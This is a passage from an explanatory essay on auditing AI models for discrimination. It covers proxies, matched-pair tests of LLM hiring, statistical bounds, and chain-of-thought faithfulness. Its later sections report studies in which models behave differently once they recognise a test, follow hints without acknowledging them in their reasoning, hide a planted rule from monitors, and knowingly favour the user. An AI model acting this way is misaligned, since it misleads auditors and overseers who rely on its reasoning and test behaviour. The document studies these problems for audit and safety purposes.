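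Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity, which only requires each group to receive each outcome at the same rate. The paper shows that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. An auditor has to judge the model as it is, so the need for a modification matters. For example, the lender that approves high-income applicants from group 0 and low-income applicants from group 1 has demographic parity but is not counterfactually fair.

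### Exempting some features

An employer is sometimes allowed to use a feature that differs between groups, such as weightlifting ability when hiring firefighters. In *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) try to separate the disparity explained by such exempt features from the rest. They define having no disparity at all as counterfactual fairness.

Dutta and colleagues show that a rule allowing any effect of group that passes through an exempt feature can permit a model that decides purely by group. Suppose the exempt feature is a coding-test score, which is the sum of ability and a bonus that only one gender gets, and an aptitude-test score measures ability alone. A model that subtracts the aptitude score from the coding score is left with just the bonus, so it hires purely by gender. The rule allows this because gender affects the decision only through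 the coding score, and the aptitude score by itself is unrelated to gender.

Comparing people with the same exempt score does not solve the problem either. If a model ignores the biased coding score and hires on ability alone, then among men and women with equal coding scores, those who got the bonus have less ability, so they are hired less often. The comparison shows a disparity even though changing an applicant's gender would not change any decision.

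Dutta and colleagues list six properties that a measure of non-exempt disparity should have, and prove that no measure based only on observed data can have all six. The proof compares two situations that produce the same data. For example, suppose a program shows a job advertisement to men with high coding scores and women with low ones, and half of each gender scores high. If the scores are accurate, skilled women never see the advertisement. If the test is scored backwards for women, the program corrects the error and reaches skilled people of both genders. The program and the data on gender, scores and decisions are identical in both cases, so even an auditor with white-box access would need to know how the scores came about to tell them apart.

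Dutta and colleagues give a measure with all six properties, but calculating it requires the true causal model. They also offer measures that need only observed data, though each lacks some of the properties.

### When a proxy is also a reason

People who object to proxies often mean different things. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, identifies seven elements that writers combine in various ways. Model C clearly has five of them:

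| Element | Meaning | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The proxy predicts the prohibited information | Yes, with a 90% match |
| Proxy use | The proxy affects the output | Yes |
| Target unused | The model does not use the prohibited information itself | Yes |
| Bottom-line impact | Outcomes are associated with the prohibited information | Yes, 45% approval against 5% |
| Consequential use | Using the proxy causes that association | Yes, since dropping the postcode gives model A |
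| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the proxy because it predicts the prohibited information | Depends on how C came to be |
| Substitution | The model uses the proxy because it does not use the prohibited information | Depends on how C came to be |

An auditor could test for substitution by retraining the model with group as an extra input. If the new model relies less on postcode, that suggests postcode was standing in for group. Tschantz warns that the test can mislead when two inputs are equally good predictors. Some training methods split the weight evenly between them, so each appears to be a proxy for the other.

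A feature's ability to predict a protected attribute is a weak basis for accusing a model of using it as a proxy, since almost any two interesting facts about people are somewhat correlated. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) still defines proxies as features that correlate with protected attributes, and notes that policymakers may expect developers to remove the strong ones. Tschantz's counterexample is a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia from a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The test result is associated with race, but it bears so directly on the disease that it would be odd to say the model uses it as a proxy for race. Requiring that the feature and the attribute each predict the other doesn't solve the problem. In a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, the locker room someone uses would meet this requirement as a proxy for sex, even if a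 model used it only to predict which exit they will leave by.

Tschantz concludes that proxy discrimination has no single correct definition, and that attempts to detect and eliminate it as such will either adopt an artificially narrow meaning or rule out almost all classification. This seems to be a sound warning against using capacity as the test, but some of the narrower meanings still separate cases that people want to separate.

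The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz focus on why the proxy is useful. Their definition, as Weerts and colleagues explain it, covers a proxy that predicts the outcome because of a causal link between the protected attribute and that outcome. For example, an insurer might use membership of a support group for Huntington's disease as a stand-in for the gene that causes the disease. The definition excludes a hiring model that uses an applicant's vocabulary because vocabulary reflects education, even if education also affects religious belief. For model C, one can check whether postcode still predicts repayment among people of the same group. If it does not, its predictive value comes entirely from group.

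Many features would pass that check and still disadvantage a group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst's observation that criteria relevant to a decision can also reliably predict membership of a protected class. Removing these criteria makes decisions less accurate. Sharma notes, for example, that credit scores differ between demographic groups, but that US lenders do not treat them as posing a risk of disparate treatment.

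However, a feature can predict the recorded outcome without being a legitimate reason. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that uses arrest records to predict crime by neighbourhood. Race affects where people live because housing is segregated, and the police make more arrests where they patrol more. Neighbourhood could then pass the check by predicting arrests among residents of the same race, even though it reflects only where the city sent its police.

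## Experiments that change one fact in the input

A matched-pair audit requires only a model's decisions on the two inputs in each pair, not a causal model or access to the model's internals. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) traces the method to an experiment on human employers, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. CVs with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a callback gap of 1.6 percentage points.

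An employer who received the same CV under two names would notice, so such experiments compare averages over many applications. Each query to a language model can start afresh, which lets an auditor submit the same CV under both names and compare the two answers directly. Gao and colleagues did this with fourteen models:

1. They collected 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and invented four candidates for each.
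2. They wrote each candidate's profile twice, with the same education, work history, age and gender, once under a distinctively Black name and once under a distinctively White one. This gave 24,024 pairs.
3. They submitted each profile separately, telling the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
4. They counted the flips, meaning pairs with two different answers, separately for each direction.
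5. They tested whether the two counts differed by more than chance would explain.

For the last step they used McNemar's test. If the name favours neither group, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test value is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), and chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. These are the results for three of the models, where the flip rate is the share of all pairs that flipped:

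| Model | Only the White name got an interview | Only the Black name got an interview | Flip rate | Test value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 186 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | 0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | 47 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap.

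GPT-5.4-mini passes McNemar's test, yet it has the highest flip rate of the three models. The test measures whether a model favours one group on balance, not whether it used the name. GPT-5.4-mini's 1,775 flips suggest that it did use the name, unless many happened at random.

### Letting a model choose what to test

Gao and colleagues decided in advance to test race and gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model propose what to test. They looked for facts that shift a model's decisions but that the model rarely gives as a reason. They audited seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,336 CVs, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

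For each task, OpenAI's o3 model read 30 varied inputs and listed facts that might sway a biased human. A second model then wrote two versions of each application, changing the fact in opposite directions and leaving the rest unchanged. A third model checked whether the versions differed in other ways, which eliminated 42% of the candidate facts. The audited model gave one decision per version. Testing began with about 200 applications, and the number roughly doubled at each stage. Testing stopped early if the evidence for an effect became very strong or the chance of finding one became negligible.

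At the usual 5% threshold, testing a hundred facts that have no effect would produce about five false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of facts tested, typically 30 to 190 per model.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Over 2,500 inputs, it approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 approvals. If religion had no effect, an imbalance that large would occur by chance about once in a million tries.

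The gender and race effects all went the same way, favouring women and applicants associated with minority groups:

| Task | Gender effects | Race and ethnicity effects |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 points | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 points |
| Loans | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 points | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| University admissions | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 points | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 points |

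Researchers had already found gender and race effects in the same CVs by hand. The automated search also found effects that nobody had thought to look for. QwQ-32B was 4 points more likely to interview candidates who spoke Spanish, though the job did not require it, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications in formal or fluent English by 3 to 5 points.

About a third of the 52 detected effects have a reported 95% confidence interval that includes zero, even though the effects are significant. The study calculated these intervals with a formula for two independent samples, which ignores the pairing and so tends to make the intervals too wide.

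### Why finding no effect is weak evidence

A model could use a fact in a fifth of its decisions and still pass this audit. If 250 of 2,500 pairs flip in one direction and 250 in the other, McNemar's test shows no imbalance. The lender that applies opposite income rules to the two groups would also pass. In the Blind Spot study, 5% to 20% of pairs flipped, but the detected effects averaged 3.4 points, so many flips cancelled out.

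Opposite effects of race could easily cancel out in a hiring audit. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that models favoured non-White candidates when the job advertisement used inclusive language and penalised them when it used coded language about cultural fit. If one model did both, an audit that pooled the two kinds of advertisement could find no net effect.

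The audit can also miss small effects that all go in the same direction. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4 to 5 points with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs. They repeated the loan audit of one model five times and found the gender effect every time, but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

Some blank results come from facts the study never fully tested. The study dropped any fact that a model often cited as a reason, and o3 did not propose the same facts for every model. Grok 4.1 Fast has no listed effects in university admissions, but the procedure had removed 87% of the candidate facts because Grok mentioned them often.

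### How many pairs a claim of non-use needs

To support a claim of non-use, an auditor should count every flip, whichever way it goes. Suppose that the model always gives the same answer to the same input, and that changing the fact would flip a share p of all decisions. The probability that n randomly chosen pairs contain no flip is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest flip rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

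(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Pairs tested, with no flips | 95% upper bound on the flip rate | Flips per million decisions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A sample of 3,000 pairs with no flips supports the claim that the flip rate is under 0.1%. A single flip would raise that upper bound to about 0.16%.

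The bound holds only for the population the auditor sampled. If 30 of the 3,000 applicants belong to a minority group, the audit supports only "under 10%" for that group. The bound also assumes independent pairs, so four candidates for the same job provide less evidence than four candidates for different jobs. Someone searching deliberately for a flip may still find one, as happened with the small networks that passed random testing.

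The bound also applies only to the change the auditor made. When an input contains several copies of a fact, as in the three-copies example, changing one copy may have no effect even though the model uses the fact.

Changing one fact can also change a model's score without changing its decision. Suppose a lender's model scores applicants out of 100, approves those with at least 60, and deducts one point from everyone in group 1. The deduction changes the decision only for applicants who would otherwise score between 60 and 61. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that changing protected attributes flipped 8.0% of decisions in one dataset and 2.7% in another, and notes that flips must occur near the decision boundary. An auditor with access to the scores would see the one-point deduction in the first pair of inputs that differ only in group. An auditor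 with only the decisions should include many borderline applicants, but cannot apply the flip rate from that sample to applicants in general.

### When the same input gets different answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different decisions. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave an AI agent sixteen invented medical cases, ran each one ten times unchanged, and compared every pair of runs. The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for whether to escalate a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to urge caution about controlled drugs. Five other models had overall rates between 2.5% and 23.7%.

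At a rate of 8.7%, an auditor who tested 3,000 pairs would expect about 260 flips even if the changed fact had no effect at all. A clean sample would practically never occur. The auditor has to ask how many flips there are beyond the ones that randomness produces, and Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the answer for a yes-or-no decision:

expected flip rate = average rate of self-disagreement + (shift in probability)²

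Suppose a model approves an applicant 50% of the time under one name and 60% under another. Two runs under the first name disagree 50% of the time, and two runs under the second disagree 48% of the time, for an average of 49%. One run under each name produces different decisions 50% of the time, so a ten-point difference in approval rates raises the flip rate only one point above that average.

Counting flips is therefore an inefficient way to detect a small shift. Detecting the rise in the flip rate from 49% to 50% with 80% probability would take about 40,000 pairs and as many repeat runs. If the shift is the same for all applicants, an auditor could detect the change in approvals, from 50% to 60%, with about 400 pairs. McNemar's test remains valid when a model answers partly at random, because randomness is equally likely to make a pair differ in either direction. The Blind Spot study could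 therefore take one answer per version from such models. But the test misses opposing shifts that cancel out.

An auditor who wants to rule out opposing shifts has to run each version of each application many times. If the approval probability is near one half, estimating the shift for one applicant to within five percentage points takes about 770 runs of each version. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar apply the same idea to free text such as legal advice in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025). They collect many answers to a prompt, then many more with one word of the prompt replaced. They compare how similar the original answers are to one another with how similar they are to the new ones.

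Developers can often reduce the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most likely word each time. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests at this setting, three of the four models that they ran locally gave consistent answers across five repeats, but a model hosted by an outside provider still gave inconsistent ones. Gao and colleagues used temperature zero and treated their models' answers as deterministic. Without repeat runs on identical profiles, it is unclear how many of GPT-5.4-mini's 1,775 flips came from the names. Results from an audit at temperature zero also may not apply to a product that runs at a higher temperature.

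### Would the audit have noticed?

An audit that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a real problem. Researchers can test this by planting a problem and seeing whether the auditor finds it. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to approve or reject loans because of a chosen fact and to hide this in its reasoning. Their method detected 34 of 40 such hidden rules. However, the model was told to *always* apply the rule, so the result is little evidence of how well the method detects a rule that affects a few per cent of applicants.

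Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted effects of different sizes. They had five current models assess job, credit and medical applications under names that signalled race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant effect after correction. In one format, the models ranked four applications at a time, and for the medical applications Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the rankings:

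| Planted disparity, in rank positions | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The two smaller disparities were indistinguishable from zero, so this part of the audit could not have ruled out effects of that size. For job applications, Vohra and Ravikiran decided in advance that they wanted to exclude a disparity of 0.067 positions. After collecting 3,000 more rankings, they found that any penalty for Black applicants was at most 0.052 positions. This is a much stronger result than failing to find an effect, but it is an average, and opposing effects on individuals could still cancel out.

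Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested an AI auditor on models with planted flaws. They trained eight models on stroke patients' records and made three flawed copies of each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, using only queries and without being told which were flawed.

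GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversals. Liu and Yang's script for detecting these three kinds of flaw found all 24. By the same arithmetic as for matched pairs, a script that misses about 12% of such flaws could still find 24 out of 24. The prompt told GPT-6 Astra which kinds of problem to report, so the test does not show how well it would find a kind that nobody had anticipated.

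GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check against the audited model's average behaviour, 60% failed, often because the reported effect was real but small. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the unflawed models, so an auditor like this could rarely clear a model, but it is useful for finding possible problems to test.

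### Does changing a name change race?

Names also carry information about social class, age and how foreign someone seems. If a model rejects one name and accepts another, the reason may be one of these instead of race. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from the class associations of names. Some edits in the Blind Spot study have a similar problem. For example, changing "Neil" to "Neila" also replaces a common name with a rare one.

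Auditors can partly deal with this by varying the signal. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 pairs of first names and surnames, and leaving out any one of them barely changed their main results. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender with names, pronouns and explicit descriptions, and the effects they detected all went in the same direction. Bellibatlu and colleagues designed control conditions that add an irrelevant attribute or a rare word, to see how much a model reacts to any change in the text.

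The bigger risk in claiming that a model does not use race is that the name signals race too weakly. A model that does not associate a name with a race will not change its decision when the name changes, but it may still treat people differently when something else makes their race clear. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes research in which language models expressed positive attitudes about African Americans openly, but highly negative ones when only the dialect of a text indicated race.

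The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu have a more fundamental objection. They argue that race is partly made up of social relations and meanings, including what people associate with a neighbourhood, a school or a way of speaking, so an experimenter cannot change a person's race while keeping everything else the same. An experiment that holds these fixed and changes a label therefore does not show how the decision-maker would treat someone of another race. Deciding whether a practice is racial discrimination also requires a moral judgement about how people should be treated given what race means in their society, and no experiment can supply that judgement.

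An auditor of software can reply with a more modest claim. Bellibatlu and colleagues say that swapping a patient's description tests whether the model responds to those words, not what would have happened if the patient had belonged to another group. It can be true that changing the name flips fewer than 0.1% of decisions, whichever theory of race is correct. But the objection does seem to hold against inferring "the model ignores race" from "the model ignores this name". Model C would pass any test that changed only names, even though its approval rates are very unequal.

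### Models that recognise a test

Auditors also have to assume that a model treats test applications like real ones. A model that behaved better whenever it suspected a test could pass a matched-pair audit and still use the prohibited information in real decisions. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

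Some evidence, though not from discrimination audits, suggests that current models change their behaviour in tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told in the first line of the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these findings very tentative.

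A model might notice that it is being tested and still behave as usual, so noticing does not by itself invalidate the result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes its latest model's behaviour.

Models can easily recognise matched pairs when they see both versions together. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the names, and later asked what the request had been for. The models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time when the applications also differed in quality, which disguised the comparison, and never when the applications were submitted one at a time. The models ranked the four identical applications equally every time, but they did the same when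 the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal rankings are not necessarily evidence of fairness.

The disguise may be less effective than these figures suggest. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models a list of possible purposes that included a fairness test, the models chose the fairness test for 70% of the disguised comparisons. But they also chose it for 74% of comparisons with no difference in race or gender, so the list may have prompted the answer.

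An auditor can make the model less likely to recognise a test by submitting the applications separately, in the same format as real ones and mixed in with them. To measure the effect of suspicion, the auditor can run the same pairs again with a line announcing a fairness test. If the flip rate falls, the model's behaviour depends on whether it expects a test, and the rate from the first run is the better guide to real decisions. If the rate stays the same, that is weaker evidence that suspicion has no effect, because the model may have recognised the test the first time too.

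## What models say they used, and what happens when they are told to ignore something

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an auditor can often read it. The Blind Spot study found facts that shifted models' decisions but that the models rarely gave as reasons. So if a lender's model discusses an applicant's income and debts but never mentions the applicant's group, group may still have affected the decision.

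### The hint experiment

To find out how much such silence is worth, researchers plant a fact whose effect they can measure. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these swayed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this version:

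1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in only 39%. Young later tested twelve models with published weights on 498 questions. The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double its earlier figure. To explain the increase, Young suggests that the new hints were more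 explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the new test defined acknowledgement more broadly.

The definition matters a great deal. Young had two systems grade the same cases. The first, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The second searched for keywords and sent only the cases without a match to a panel of three models.

| What the hint says | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
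|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model that writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then argues for C would pass the keyword search. It takes judgement to decide whether the model has admitted to relying on the professor.

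These rates cover only cases where the hint had an effect. An auditor needs to know how likely it is that a fact had an effect when the reasoning does not acknowledge it. Young's figures allow a rough estimate. The five kinds of hint in the table produced 29,880 runs. The model switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of them, and Claude Sonnet 4 found no acknowledgement in 3,115 of those. If none of the other 19,604 runs acknowledged the hint, the model had switched in about 14% of all runs without an acknowledgement. If some of them did acknowledge it, the share is higher. Some of the switches may be chance, because Young ran each prompt only once. The percentage would also differ for a fact that sways a model less often than these hints did.

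An auditor who sees only the final answer learns even less. In a cruder keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Some researchers think these experiments underrate written reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's computation is highly parallel, so any verbal account must omit some of it. An explanation that leaves out a hint may therefore be incomplete rather than false. This is a fair defence of written reasoning as a source of information, but it does not help a lender prove non-use. The explanation "I refused the loan because the income was low" can be true even if the model also used the applicant's group. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to disclose every critical cause, and an explanation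 offered as proof of non-use must meet at least that standard.

### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Emmons and colleagues (2025) made a different reply in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer the model could have given anyway from reasoning the model needs to reach its answer. When the hint is a professor's answer, the model can copy it without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint in its written reasoning. But if the hint is a puzzle, the model may have to write out the steps to solve it.

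*CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) repeated this test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One of its harder hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. With simple hints, every model silently followed the hint more often than it chose the same answer without one, by between 3 percentage points (GPT-OSS-120B) and 38 (GPT-5.5). With the harder hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that followed them usually worked them out openly. But some models may have ignored the harder hints or failed to solve them, so the low rate does not show that they would have been open about every one.

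METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dealt with this problem by using only clues that its models could solve and usually followed. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) reports 21,272 runs in which models needed written reasoning to use the clue. A model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps for solving it in only three of these runs.

The reply is convincing for complicated plans but seems to offer little reassurance about lending, where reading "group: 1" on a form and marking the applicant down takes no more working out than copying a professor's answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) show that when a task is easy, a model's answer can depend only loosely on its written reasoning. They took correct solutions by a small model, Gemma-2-9B, corrupted one written step, and made the model continue from there. The model reached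 a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time on school mathematics problems, but 40.9% of the time on a set of harder reasoning problems with the same kinds of corruption.

Task difficulty also differs between models. Dhoot and Hao found that most of the models they tested needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. So even if one model had to write down its use of some information, an auditor cannot assume that a more capable model will write it down too.

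Whether a model's reasoning discloses that it used a piece of information also depends on where the information came from. In most hint experiments the hint is in the user's message, but an AI agent may come across an applicant's religion in an email it has looked up. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models cues about a user's preferences, such as political leaning. For answers that followed the preference, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All fifteen models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All of them also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history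 than when a summary stated it.

Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, then measured how often answers followed a preference with no record of the decision. The instruction narrowed the gap in this rate between tools and user messages on seven models but widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded use became more common for cues in the user's message.

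### Comparing a model with a blinded copy of itself

A lender might skip the explanations and tell the model to ignore the applicant's group. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether this works. They adapted 65 scenarios from an existing dataset. Each involved a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, and "yes" was always the better outcome for that person. Each scenario had eight versions, one for every combination of two genders and four races, with otherwise identical wording. This gave 520 versions. Another 65 left out race and gender and referred to the person as "they". The answers to these show what the same model decides without that information.

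Christian and Mazor measured the answers in logits. A logit is the score that a language model gives to a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. Subtracting the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes" gives the logarithm of the odds:

logit("yes") − logit("no") = ln( P(yes) / P(no) )

A difference of 0 means the two answers are equally likely. Adding 1.34 multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 3.8, which turns a 50% chance into 79%. Adding 3.85 multiplies them by 47 and turns 50% into 98%. The same shift changes the probability much less when a "yes" is already very likely. If the chance is 99.75%, adding 3.85 raises it to 99.995%, so a large gap in logits does not necessarily mean that many decisions changed.

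For each version, Christian and Mazor took the distance between the model's answer and its answer to the same scenario without race and gender, ignoring the direction. These are the averages for the two models they tested:

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about race or gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Do not discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
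| A question about what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version in the same conversation, and a request to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. Asking for the decision the model would have made without the information, which is what the lender wants, produced the largest gap.

Yet the first three instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people and Qwen still favoured women under two of them. When the models could see the redacted version, neither showed a significant race or gender difference. An instruction can reduce the difference between groups and still widen the gap, because the gap compares each score with the one the model gives when it does not know the applicant's group. Suppose a model gives every applicant 0 when it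 does not know their group. With the group on the form, it gives 1 to applicants from group 0 and −1 to those from group 1, so the groups are 2 apart and the average gap is 1. If an instruction then makes it give everyone 5, the difference between groups falls to 0 and the average gap grows to 5.

In the experiment, when the models were asked what they would have decided without the facts, they became much more likely to answer "yes", especially in scenarios where their blinded answer was "no". A matched-pair test would not detect a shift that is the same for every group, but such a shift matters if the lender has promised to decide as though it had never seen the information.

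Averages also hid cases where the bias changed direction. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 at first favoured men by 0.67 logits. When asked to answer as if it did not know the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95 logits.

Part of the gap may come from the instruction's added words rather than from a failure to ignore the facts. Those words could change the answer even if the scenario didn't mention race or gender. Adding the same instruction to the redacted scenarios would separate the two effects. Both models are now old, and they answered in a single word without written reasoning, so the figures may not apply to current models.

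Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. The copy sees only that prompt, so if the prompt leaves out race and gender, the copy's decision is actually blinded, and the model no longer has to guess what a blinded decision would be. On their own, the models used the tool in at most 35% of cases, and rarely or never when told only not to discriminate. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 still left gendered pronouns in 33% of the prompts it sent, and Qwen in 78%.

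The researchers therefore supplied correctly redacted calls themselves and observed how the models used the replies. Both models mostly adopted the blinded copy's decision. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they had no instruction, and no significant group bias remained. The call also leaves a record that an auditor can check, including any case where the model overrode its copy. The blinding covers only what someone removed, so a postcode left in the prompt could still act as a proxy for group.

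A second experiment used 60 disputes between the user and another person. Switching which side was the user's moved GPT-4.1's support for a position by 9.34 logits on average. Telling it not to favour the user made it favour the other side by 5.94 logits. Its overrides were more revealing than in the first experiment. When shown the decision of a copy that had not been told who the user was, GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of decisions that favoured the user and 76% of those that did not. Christian and Mazor take this as a sign that the model favours the user partly knowingly.

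### Jurors and judges told to disregard evidence

People also have difficulty ignoring what they know. In research on hindsight bias, which goes back to a 1975 study by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who know a fact misjudge what they would have thought without it. Christian and Mazor note that the bias persists even when experimenters tell people to overcome it. Psychologists can't question a copy of the same person who never learned the fact, so they usually compare a group that learned it with a group that did not.

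Courts depend on jurors' ability to ignore information when a judge tells them to disregard inadmissible evidence, which is evidence that the rules of the trial exclude. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and instructions to disregard it did not effectively eliminate the shift. The remaining effect was small but robust, according to a passage quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, instructions worked less well if they gave no reason or said that the evidence had been obtained illegally.

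Instructions to ignore something can also backfire. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes a study from the 1950s in which mock jurors learned that a defendant was insured. Those told to disregard this awarded more money than those who heard it without objection. Sandberg and colleagues had more success with a package of four measures, which included giving a substantive reason for the exclusion and asking jurors to commit in advance to disregarding such evidence. Mock jurors who received the package convicted less often. To show that they ignored the evidence, however, their conviction rate would have to match that of jurors who never heard it. Some earlier studies found that mock jurors overcorrected and fell below that rate, much as GPT-4.1 overcorrected with the scholarship.

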